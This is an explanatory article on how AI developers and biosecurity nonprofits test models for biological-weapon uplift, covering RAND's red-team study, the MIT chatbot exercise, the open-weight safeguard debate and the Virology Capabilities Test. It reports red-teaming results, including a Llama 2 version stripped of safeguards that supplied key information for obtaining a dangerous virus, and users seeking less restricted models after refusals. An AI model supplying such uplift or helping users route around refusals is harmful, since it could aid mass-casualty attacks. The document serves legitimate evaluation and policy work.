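# Biosecurity nonprofits and outside scrutiny of AI-enabled biological risk

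## Biosecurity nonprofits and the tests AI companies run on themselves

Biosecurity is the effort to keep people from causing disease outbreaks, deliberately or accidentally, and to limit the harm when that fails. For decades, people in the field worked mainly on laboratories, stocks of dangerous microbes and treaties. Since 2023, several biosecurity nonprofits have also tested whether AI systems could help someone make a biological weapon, and have pressed AI developers and governments to act on the results. The developers run similar tests on their own models, and their own staff decide how the results affect a release. How much the nonprofits can add depends on what the companies already do well and where their self-testing falls short.

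Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that almost every AI leader its journalists ask in private says their greatest fear is a pathogen that spreads too quietly and quickly to stop. It calls this scenario plausible but not likely. The risk is hard to estimate from past attacks. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer, for *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026), that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks ever, which makes it hard to tell whether lack of knowledge has held attackers back.

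### Novices and experts

An AI system might help people with little training reproduce a known dangerous biological agent (the novice threat), or help experts design a new one (the expert threat).

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses both as thresholds in its safety policy. A model reaches CB-1 (CB for chemical and biological) if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need for a novel weapon. Anthropic gives these definitions in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), the document in which the company reports its tests of the models at release.

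Different technology drives each threat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which summarises a Washington round table of more than 50 experts, describes general-purpose language models as lowering barriers for a wide range of users. Biological AI tools, which developers train on biological data to predict or design proteins, genes or genomes, may extend what skilled people can do. A novice gets little from using such a tool directly. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure-prediction tool, and found the output hard to interpret. AI agents could partly close that gap by running the tools for a user and explaining the results in ordinary language, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) treats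 as a new pathway to misuse.

Specialists disagree about which threat deserves more attention. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that a powerful AI for rent would make its intelligence available to malicious but otherwise average people, and that if enough of them exist, one will eventually kill on a huge scale. Sceptics point out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history remains the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. That record suggests that very few trained people want to attack anyone, but it is mostly not evidence of how many untrained people would try if the skills were easy to acquire.

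Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors, such as a disgruntled virologist with AI help, than about novices. States are also sophisticated actors. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the US intelligence community's judgement, in its 2026 threat assessment, that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

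### Between information and an attack

Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the policy institute RAND, said in an October 2026 interview with the institute that getting information out of a model is one small step in a long process. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, then design, build and test the agent, make it into a weapon and release it. Guerra sees technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout this process.

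AI most directly affects the knowledge barrier. Materials are another barrier, because companies that make synthetic DNA can check what a customer orders and who the customer is, a practice known as synthesis screening. A third is hands-on skill, which researchers call tacit knowledge because people acquire it by doing the work and struggle to write it down. In Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023), the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said that each stage needs different, highly trained specialists, and that AI cannot replicate the wisdom that comes from working in a laboratory. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the nonprofit SecureBio, takes a different view. He suggested to Transformer that people may call such knowledge tacit because they cannot hold so many scattered facts in their heads without years of experience to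 connect them, whereas a language model can.

This disagreement affects what a written test of laboratory troubleshooting can show. If Götting is right, the test measures something that does hold attackers back. But if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, a model could score perfectly and still leave a novice unable to do the laboratory work, and only a trial in a real laboratory would reveal this.

Attackers have also failed at the operational stage. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made a chemical nerve agent but released it badly on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people when a competent release might have killed hundreds. Most AI evaluations cover the design and production of an agent, and Götting considers the operational side less well understood.

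Different attackers face different barriers, so the useful defences also differ. RAND (2026), announcing a strategy that Guerra led, argues that cutting off materials and information may disrupt a lone individual, while a state programme or well-funded group responds more to higher costs and a greater chance of being caught. The strategy's nine layers include safeguards on AI models, wider screening of orders, monitoring of AI use, and rapid response to outbreaks. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that most of what would reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. Even a perfect test of an AI model would therefore inform only some of these defences.

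### How a developer tests its own model

Most leading AI firms now run their own biosecurity evaluations, according to *BioTIER* (2026), a paper that proposes a new test of when models should decline biological requests. The system card for Mythos 5.1 gives a fairly full account of how one company does this. Mythos 5.1 shares an underlying model with Fable 5.1, which has stricter safeguards.

Testing usually starts with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that developers use to score and compare models. They are easy to repeat, and a computer can often grade the answers. For the CB-1 threshold, Anthropic ran long virology tasks, a multiple-choice virology test with images, and a test involving synthesis screening. For CB-2, it used two tasks in predicting or designing biological sequences, one of which had scores from 57 human participants for comparison.

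Red-teaming here means that experts play the adversary, or probe the model for harmful behaviour, and then judge how much it helped them. Anthropic's panels rated uplift, which is how much more people can do with AI than with other resources such as the internet. On the company's scale, 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search, and 4 means rare insights that a world-leading expert might offer. The biologists' median score for Mythos 5.1 was 2, which means the model's help saves an expert meaningful time.

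An uplift study tries to measure the same quantity by experiment, ideally by giving one group the model and another group only ordinary resources. Such trials are slow and expensive, so developers often run less rigorous tests. In one exercise for Mythos 5.1, five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in language models for 16 hours on a defensive problem in agriculture. Graders could not reliably tell the subject specialists' plans from the generalists'. Every team had the model, though, so the exercise compares two kinds of biologist. Its evidence about the model's contribution is mainly the participants' opinion, with seven of nine saying they could not have finished the task without the model.

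Any of these methods can understate what a model can do. A model trained to be harmless may refuse to answer, and a tester might mistake the refusal for a lack of knowledge. Developers therefore try to draw out a model's best performance (elicitation), and often test a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. Anthropic used such a version for its red-teaming and its CB-1 benchmarks, and found that even this version occasionally refused or underperformed.

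The company then compares the evidence with its thresholds and chooses safeguards. For models it treats as having reached CB-1, Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers (separate programs that read prompts or answers and block or flag dangerous ones), rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The current version, Fable 5.2, still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Life-science organisations can apply for access to the less restricted Mythos.

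OpenAI follows a similar sequence. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends those safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026) notes, in its summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, that by early 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all released models with extra protections because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

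### What companies see, and what they leave out

A developer can examine a model at many points in training, switch safeguards on and off, and rerun a test that went wrong. No outside tester fully shares these advantages, and outsiders have usually worked through a remote interface. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes limited access to models, limited and often unverifiable information about them, and days rather than weeks for the work. Outside access has improved in some cases. For example, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (July 2026) covers a variant of OpenAI's model without its usual guardrails.

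Outside research also tends to arrive late. One participant at the Federation of American Scientists' round table said that the studies shaping policy in 2025 appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022.

Companies also see how people use their products. Anthropic described five cases from late 2025 to mid-2026 in which scientists and state-backed groups sought Claude's help with dual-use biology, which can serve both beneficial research and harm. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, recounts one case in which a classifier flagged a request for help with a grant application. The user had ties to a military research institute and, after a refusal, tried to reach less restricted models. Evaluators who test a model before release can learn what it can do, but they don't see how such users behave. Even with usage data, companies have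 difficulty judging intent, because vaccine research and weapons research can involve the same questions.

Some of the evidence should stay private. Biosecurity specialists call true information an infohazard if publishing it could help someone cause harm, and detailed test answers or records of failed safeguards can qualify. Companies can work with such material internally, but they do not have all of it. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Transformer quotes, that restricted access to information limited its understanding of the actors it was trying to guard against.

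Despite these advantages, the company doing the testing has a conflict of interest because it wants to sell the model. Testing before release sometimes happens under significant time pressure, and a finding of danger can delay a product or make it less useful. The choice of test can also hide differences between models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) give an example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* OpenAI used a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting, in which the model picks a single right answer. On this version, o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1, so someone who read only the company's report would have seen no progress. When SecureBio ran its own harder format, which requires the full set of right answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 only 35%. The easier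 format may have reached saturation, the point at which models score so high that a test no longer tells them apart or rules out risk. OpenAI's choice of format does not suggest concealment, since SecureBio published a recommended format only after the o3 report.

Reed and colleagues also looked at what companies leave unpublished. They compared three reports from spring 2025, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which has co-authors from SecureBio. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report complied in part or in full. No report gave an example question, fully described elicitation, or stated concretely what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. The Gemini report compared the model's scores with those of earlier Gemini models but not with those of human experts. When Reed and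 colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although one of the expert scores came from a harder version of the test. All three reports predate the checklist, and they were among the most detailed of their time.

AI companies have published more since then, but the problem remains. Anthropic now also issues periodic risk reports, in which it makes a case about the overall danger its models pose. It published its *Risk Report* (2026) with redactions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the company that its newest model had not reached CB-2, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what score would have counted as reaching it.

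The usual remedy in other industries is an independent check. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone elsewhere. They add that even when AI developers share non-public information, they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. The companies' written promises leave room for this influence. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind commit to outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible".

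### The organisations

SecureBio and Active Site do the testing most similar to the companies' own. SecureBio works on pandemic preparedness and AI evaluation, and tests models before their public release. It also writes benchmarks, and all three kinds of automated CB-1 test in Anthropic's system card come wholly or partly from SecureBio. An outside organisation can therefore shape a company's self-testing without having access to the model. Active Site runs laboratory experiments with people to find out whether AI helps beginners with physical work.

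Other nonprofits mainly do research and advise governments. RAND, an American institute with a long history in defence policy, studies language models and biological AI tools, and has tested how well safeguards hold on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. It works with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, on rating the misuse potential of biological tools, and is now extending that work through RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security approaches the subject from public health. In The Cipher Brief's *Assessing the Dangers of AI and Biosecurity*, its director, Tom Inglesby, called for international guardrails, arguing that AI could lower the barriers to biological constructs with very severe consequences.

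The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) concentrate on norms and practical controls. NTI has recommended that developers of biological AI tools restrict the riskier ones to verified users. IBBIS, which grew out of NTI's work, develops standards and free software for synthesis screening.

Government institutes are a separate group, with public money and access to classified knowledge. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release, and the US government has a counterpart at its standards agency, NIST. People move between the sectors. Guerra, for example, helped build the US government's testing capacity before she joined RAND, as she explains in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). Help Net Security names three outside testers of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2: the UK institute, the consultancy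 Frontier Design, and METR, a nonprofit best known for measuring how well AI works on its own. None of them is a biosecurity nonprofit. The Frontier Model Forum publishes useful technical papers on biological risk, but it is an industry body whose members and funders are AI developers.

It is getting harder to tell which organizations are independent of AI companies. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (October 2026) reproduces a British government announcement of an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent nonprofit with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly as credits and access to models. The lab is meant to improve outbreak detection and speed up vaccines and treatments, and the announcement gives it no role in checking the companies that back it. Evaluators also vary in how independent they are. *The California Report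 on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) reserves the term "third party" for assessors with no commercial or contractual ties to the developer, and an evaluator under contract to a company does not fully meet that standard.

### Watching without inspectors

Nonprofits took on a similar role in biological weapons long before AI. The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, has been in force since 1975 but has no formal verification system, according to NTI. Governments instead exchange information about their laboratories and programmes, which *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* describes as compensation for the lack of verification. Private groups filled part of the gap. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published a multi-volume study of chemical and biological warfare in the 1970s, and a working group at the Federation of American Scientists later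 drafted proposals for verification. In the early 2000s, organisations that had lost patience with governments founded the BioWeapons Prevention Project, a network to track states' compliance with their obligations and relevant developments in science and industry. With its support, Guthrie has written daily reports from the treaty's meetings since 2006.

The Sunshine Project, a small group with an American office in Texas, showed how much outsiders could learn from open records. Under US research guidelines, the local committees that review the safety of genetic engineering must give the public their minutes on request. In 2006 the group wrote to the committees on the federal register. Its *Sunshine Project 2006 IBC Survey* (2006) initially listed 444. The group's director, Edward Hammond, then compared the minutes of 100 institutions that had high-containment laboratories with public databases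 of federal grants. In *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond* (2007), he told a congressional subcommittee that the minutes showed review of every relevant grant at only two of the 100 institutions, and of none at 27. Another 32 had no identifiable grant to check, so the fairer figure is two out of 68. Hammond also used public documents to track the construction of new laboratories, and government agencies asked him for the data because no comprehensive official list existed.

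Hammond's method was limited because missing minutes could mean poor record-keeping as easily as missing oversight, many private laboratories fell outside any open-records law, and no document request could establish what a secret programme was doing. Still, the group could demand evidence from institutions that would rather have withheld it. The duty to disclose grew stronger in 2025, when the National Institutes of Health began to require institutions to post the minutes publicly, as University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) records. Hammond could ask for minutes without a laboratory's consent, whereas outside evaluators of AI, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* observes, need both access to the models and the developers' permission to assess them.

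## Early exercises with students and red teams, 2023 to 2025

The first outside tests of chatbots for biological risk were crude, and they needed no developer's permission because the testers used products anyone could open in a browser. RAND soon ran a more careful exercise and found no effect, but expressed much more concern in a paper the following year. Critics meanwhile argued that the early evidence was too thin to support the policies people were basing on it, especially proposals to restrict open-weight models.

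### An hour with chatbots at MIT

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2023 course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that asked non-scientist students to find out whether chatbots would help an untrained person cause a pandemic. Students and instructors formed three groups of three or four, which excluded anyone with graduate training in the sciences. Each group had an hour and one computer, with access to GPT-4 (for up to 25 questions), GPT-3.5, Bing, Google's Bard and some open models. The groups asked which viruses might cause a pandemic, how scientists obtain such viruses, and what equipment and materials the work takes.

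The chatbots answered most of the questions freely. All three groups obtained candidate viruses and references to published methods, the ones an expert would have picked, according to the paper. The paper concludes that once scientists credibly identify a virus as capable of causing a pandemic, language models will make it accessible to many people, including some with little laboratory experience.

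Elsewhere in the paper, Soice and colleagues are more careful. They write that chatbots could not yet reliably lead a non-expert to a new pandemic, and that none of the suggested viruses was especially likely to cause one. They attribute this mainly to gaps in public knowledge about dangerous viruses, and much less to the models' limits. They also call the work a qualitative classroom exercise, with no detailed records and no repeated prompts. The students had already heard experts talk about biological risk, so they were not quite ordinary novices.

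No group tried the same task with a search engine alone. Much of what the students found was already public, and an hour of ordinary searching might have turned up all of it, or very little. The exercise therefore shows that chatbots would discuss the subject, but not that they provided uplift. The students could also use search engines on their own devices during the hour, which makes the chatbots' contribution even harder to isolate.

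Soice and colleagues nonetheless made three proposals that biosecurity groups still advocate. They wanted outside specialists to test new models larger than GPT-3 before public release, developers to remove the most dangerous publications from their training data, and DNA makers to screen every order. A preliminary estimate put the publications to be removed at under 1% of the papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. Two of the five authors were affiliated with SecureBio, which later began testing models itself. One of the two, Kevin Esvelt, also had a post at the SecureDNA Foundation, which offers DNA screening.

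### RAND's red teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) supplied the missing comparison between teams with and without a language model. The RAND researchers wrote four fictional scenarios, about a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company. Twelve teams of three people played the attackers, with three teams per scenario. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models, which RAND did not identify and called A and B. RAND assigned the teams at random.

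Each team had seven weeks to write a plan for an attack, with up to 80 hours of work per member. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models. The teams did no laboratory work and could not use printed sources, the dark web or non-English sources.

Eight judges then scored the plans from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four specialists in biology rated biological feasibility, and four in security rated operational feasibility. They scored the plans alone at first, then met for two days. For each plan, the judge with the lowest score explained it, the judge with the highest score spoke next, the others added anything still unsaid, and everyone scored again. RAND combined the biological rating *B* and the operational rating *O* into a viability score *V*, using the geometric mean:

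*V* = √(*B* × *O*)

This kind of average penalises a lopsided plan, on the reasoning that an attack needs both parts to work. A plan that scores 3 on both counts gets 3.0, while one that scores 5 and 1 gets only 2.2, although the ordinary average is 3 in both cases.

The twelve teams' average scores were as follows.

| Access | Teams | Biological feasibility | Operational feasibility | Viability | Difference in viability from internet only |
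|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 4.13 | 3.06 | 3.52 | – |
| Internet and model A | 4 | 3.63 | 3.94 | 3.64 | +0.12 (p = 0.87) |
| Internet and model B | 4 | 3.13 | 2.81 | 2.96 | −0.56 (p = 0.25) |
| Either model | 8 | 3.38 | 3.38 | 3.30 | −0.22 (p = 0.64) |

Teams with a model did slightly worse on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time, and researchers usually look for a figure below 5%. The largest gain among these averages was 0.88 points, in operational feasibility with model A, but that was not significant either (p = 0.14). No plan, with or without a model, scored in the range that RAND labelled satisfactory.

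Judging from the chat logs and interviews, Model A helped little because it refused many detailed questions, so its teams went back to search engines. Model B answered more readily, but in small pieces, and its teams lost time checking the answers. RAND found some troubling answers in the logs but judged that they generally repeated information already on the internet.

RAND ran three extra teams, all with a model and all on the same scenario. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among the 15. The third was highly experienced with language models and got the highest score, 5.24. RAND attributed that result to diligent reading of academic papers rather than to the model. The score is somewhat inflated, because only four judges rated the plan and they skipped the two-day discussion, after which the other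 plans' scores had fallen by more than half a point on average. Even so, two teams with the same model and scenario ended up about four points apart, so who was on the team seems to have mattered far more than whether it had a chatbot.

### What the null result can rule out

A null result, meaning no statistically significant difference, is weak evidence that no difference exists, particularly when the sample is small. RAND's main comparison group had four teams, and one used the first page of its plan to dispute the premise of its scenario.

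Mouton and colleagues estimate that they could have detected a change of about one point on the nine-point scale, and that detecting a difference as small as 0.22 points would have required a sample ten times as large. Their published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the models' effect from about 1.2 points worse to about 0.8 points better. A true improvement of one point would have reached statistical significance only about half the time. A large benefit from those two models is therefore unlikely for plans of this kind, but a modest benefit fits the data about as well as none.

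The RAND study also provides little evidence about models without safeguards. Model A's refusals probably hindered its teams, so their scores reflect the model's safeguards as well as its knowledge. RAND did not test models that had their safeguards removed or were trained further for the task.

RAND concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the capabilities of the language models available in summer 2023. The statistics alone do not establish this, and RAND also relied on the chat logs. The plans' low scores are ambiguous, since the internet-only teams scored low too. RAND acknowledges that the task may have been very hard, or that the participants may have been poor stand-ins for real attackers, and adds that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". RAND also did not measure how far the models fell short, so nobody could tell from the study how soon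 a better model would change the conclusion.

### The case that the evidence was thin

By 2024 some biosecurity scholars were uneasy about press coverage of AI-enabled biological risk. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) collected headlines about chatbots and bioweapons and observed that they gave the impression that any malicious actor could obtain sophisticated weapons.

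The most thorough criticism of the research itself came from Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They asked whether the proposed routes from AI to biological harm were sound, and whether anyone had a reliable way to test them. They found the studies "nascent, often speculative in nature", or limited in method and transparency. They criticized the MIT exercise for lacking a baseline, arguing that what matters for policy is marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of tools people already have. They also noted that none of RAND's teams had a model without the internet, which seems less serious because almost any real attacker would have both.

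Peppin and colleagues compared these two exercises with two by AI companies. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 with 50 PhD biologists and 50 undergraduates, and found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3, but without enough detail for outsiders to judge it. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific took part in both companies' studies and in RAND's, where it supplied two of the eight judges, so the three studies were not fully independent of one another.

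Their broader objection, which Guerra also raises, was that obtaining information is only an early stage in preparing an attack. They knew of no experiment that connected a chatbot's help to the later stages, and they cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and materials those stages require. One of the two sources for that figure is Senate testimony by Esvelt, whose title refers to agents "as lethal as nuclear devices". How worrying the figure is depends on whether the reader thinks AI will increase it.

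Peppin and colleagues conclude from these studies that the chatbots of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack, compared with the internet. The studies do not support so strong a conclusion, because several small experiments without statistically significant results do not show that the effect is negligible. But Peppin and colleagues also say that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility, and they describe biological harm from AI as a future risk rather than an immediate threat.

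Later work has answered some of Peppin and colleagues' criticisms. Active Site's randomised laboratory trial tested practical work instead of written plans. Peppin and colleagues had also wanted more attention on specialised biological models and less on general-purpose ones, but the two have become harder to separate. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that agents built on language models could handle initial interactions with biological AI tools, which could lower the expertise needed to use them. Ella Guest, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 study, also worked on the 2026 paper.

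Their central doubt has held up better. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 said existing studies could not establish with certainty how much chatbots' abilities increase people's real ability to produce weapons, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *IA : des terroristes pourraient développer des armes chimiques et biologiques* (2026).

### RAND's change of view

A second RAND publication reached a very different conclusion about newer models. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that models from 2024 could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. Brent and McKelvey posted a first version in June 2025, and RAND published the final one on 31 December 2025.

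Brent and McKelvey think that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and may create a false sense of security. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and past efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses. They use these cases to list things that a technical project needs to succeed and that a language model can put into words. They then held long exchanges about a virology test case with Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and judged the models' guidance accurate.

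This is reasonable evidence that the models had the knowledge and would share it, but weaker evidence of uplift. The bomb-maker's case shows that written knowledge can sometimes be enough, but he worked in chemistry, and one success cannot show how often others fail. The exchanges had no internet-only comparison, and the authors assessed the answers without watching a beginner try to use them. In that respect the design is closer to the MIT exercise than to RAND's own 2024 study.

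The two RAND publications can both be right, since they covered different generations of models and addressed different questions. But the change in tone extends beyond one paper. Hiebert, in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, quotes an article in which RAND's president, Jason Matheny, wrote with Brent and McKelvey that the remaining barriers "are falling apart". When RAND announced its defence strategy in August 2026, Guerra said that AI "is lowering" the barriers to an attack. RAND has not published a larger version of the 2024 exercise to support this shift, which rests mostly on evidence of newer models' knowledge and capabilities.

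### The dispute over open-weight models

These exercises mattered most to people debating open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall such a model or monitor its use. In 2023 researchers held a hackathon in which participants openly posed as attackers and questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one with its safeguards and one without. The version without safeguards gave some participants nearly all the key information for obtaining a dangerous virus. The organisers concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread such abilities, however carefully developers had safeguarded the models. Like the MIT class, the hackathon had no comparison group that used only the internet.

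*Propaganda or Science*, an essay that circulated on forums about AI risk, attacked this whole body of evidence. It examined every citation about biological risk in a policy paper that it interpreted as calling for a ban on powerful open models. It concluded that the best evidence came from statements by Anthropic, based on data that no outsider could see, and that the rest traced back to a single experiment without a control group. The essay also suggested that the funder Open Philanthropy had paid for science just good enough to put in the footnotes of a case for banning open models.

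The hackathon's organisers accepted part of the criticism. One co-author, posting on the forum LessWrong as a g, agreed that their paper did not really answer whether the open models of the time were worse than an internet search. The organisers maintained that their main point was about future models. On the funding, a commenter named Smith replied that Open Philanthropy had also funded research arguing that AI is not an important contributor to biological risk, which the essay left out.

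That reply weakens the claim that the funder was buying a conclusion, but funders can also influence a field by choosing which questions to fund. RAND's *AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists a gift recommended by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) among the funds behind its biosecurity strategy, and states that donors have no influence over its findings. Sceptics have interests too. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* has several authors who worked for Cohere or Mistral AI, which release open-weight models.

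The organisers' prediction about future models has held up fairly well. In 2026 a RAND team led by Guerra tested several open-weight models and found that they were nearly as capable as frontier models and that their safeguards failed once the models were modified. Many open-weight models are also permissive even before modification. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports results for 52 models from ten developers. The most cautious model refused almost all of the dangerous prompts, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half.

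After these two results, it is no longer plausible that open models are too weak to matter or that their safeguards will hold. But neither result includes a baseline showing how much better an attacker would do with such a model than with a search engine. Guerra describes tests like her team's as snapshots and says it is really hard to test the risk from beginning to end. She also describes open-weight models as a central part of AI research and notes that people can find ways around the safeguards on closed models too.

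Closed models let a company see misuse and act on it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* illustrates this with the attempts that Anthropic detected among Claude's users, whose accounts it then banned. Supporters of open weights reply that openness also has security benefits. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter that acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They argued that open models let more people find and fix vulnerabilities, and that defenders need AI as capable as the attackers'. Those arguments are stronger for cybersecurity, which the letter discusses, than for biology, where a defender may need months to make and distribute a vaccine.

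Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argued in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that open-weight models need tests designed for the ways people can alter them. They proposed four such practices and looked for them in 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. Co-author Stephen Casper had also co-written *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*.

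## The Virology Capabilities Test

RAND's 2024 exercise took twelve teams seven weeks, too long to repeat for every new model. In April 2025 SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a benchmark of 322 questions about practical laboratory work with viruses. A computer can run and grade the test. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, outscored 94% of the virologists who had taken it.

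### Questions that a web search cannot answer

Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio recruited virologists, partly at an academic conference, who had at least a year of graduate research experience and almost six years on average. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions drawn from their own experiments. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), co-written by Dan Hendrycks, one of the test's authors, gives the number of virologists as 57.

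Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and the writers and reviewers did not know each other's identities. Non-experts then tried to answer the questions by searching the web, and SecureBio dropped the ones they could solve. Of the 322 remaining questions, 221 include an image.

SecureBio chose troubleshooting questions to test the tacit knowledge that laboratory work depends on. A doctoral student whose cells look wrong will often show colleagues a picture and ask what they would try next, and the questions imitate that conversation. However, they capture only the tacit knowledge that someone can put into words. No written test measures somatic tacit knowledge, the physical skill that comes from practice. Ho and Berg (2025) distinguish between these two kinds in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI.

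SecureBio also deliberately excluded general methods of molecular and cell biology, along with a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. Researchers use every technique in the test daily for beneficial work. SecureBio argues that a model able to troubleshoot these techniques could also troubleshoot the ones that worry biosecurity specialists. This is plausible, since laboratories use many of the same techniques on harmless and dangerous viruses, but VCT does not test it. SecureBio later wrote a companion benchmark, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, about pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse.

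### What a score of 22% means

The virologists averaged 22.1% on questions that SecureBio had matched to their specialities. VCT is much harder to guess than an ordinary exam with four options per question, where guessing would score 25%, so the virologists' average is less poor than it looks.

In the format SecureBio recommends, each question comes with between four and ten statements. A test-taker must select every correct statement and no incorrect one, and gets nothing for a partly right answer. Someone who tossed a coin for each of *n* statements would get the question right with probability

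(1/2)ⁿ

The chance of guessing a whole question correctly is 1 in 16, or about 6%, with four statements. It falls to 1 in 128, or 0.8%, with seven, the middle of the range, and to about 0.1% with ten. An expert who scores 22% is therefore doing far better than chance.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the experts' accuracy on individual statements. If a person judges each statement correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, their expected score on a seven-statement question is *p*⁷. The experts' score of 22.1% then corresponds to a *p* of about 0.81, and o3's score of 43.8% to about 0.89. These figures are only illustrative, because real questions vary in length and mistakes within a question probably go together. Still, a model can score about twice as high as the experts by misjudging around 11% of statements instead of around 19%.

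*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, provides a more direct comparison. Ten people from backgrounds such as English and philosophy worked through several benchmarks, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. On VCT they scored 5.1% without AI. Part of the gap between them and the experts is due to the test's design, because SecureBio had deleted the questions that non-experts could answer with a search engine. With the AI models of mid-2025, the same people scored 27.7%, slightly above the experts but well below o3's score on its own.

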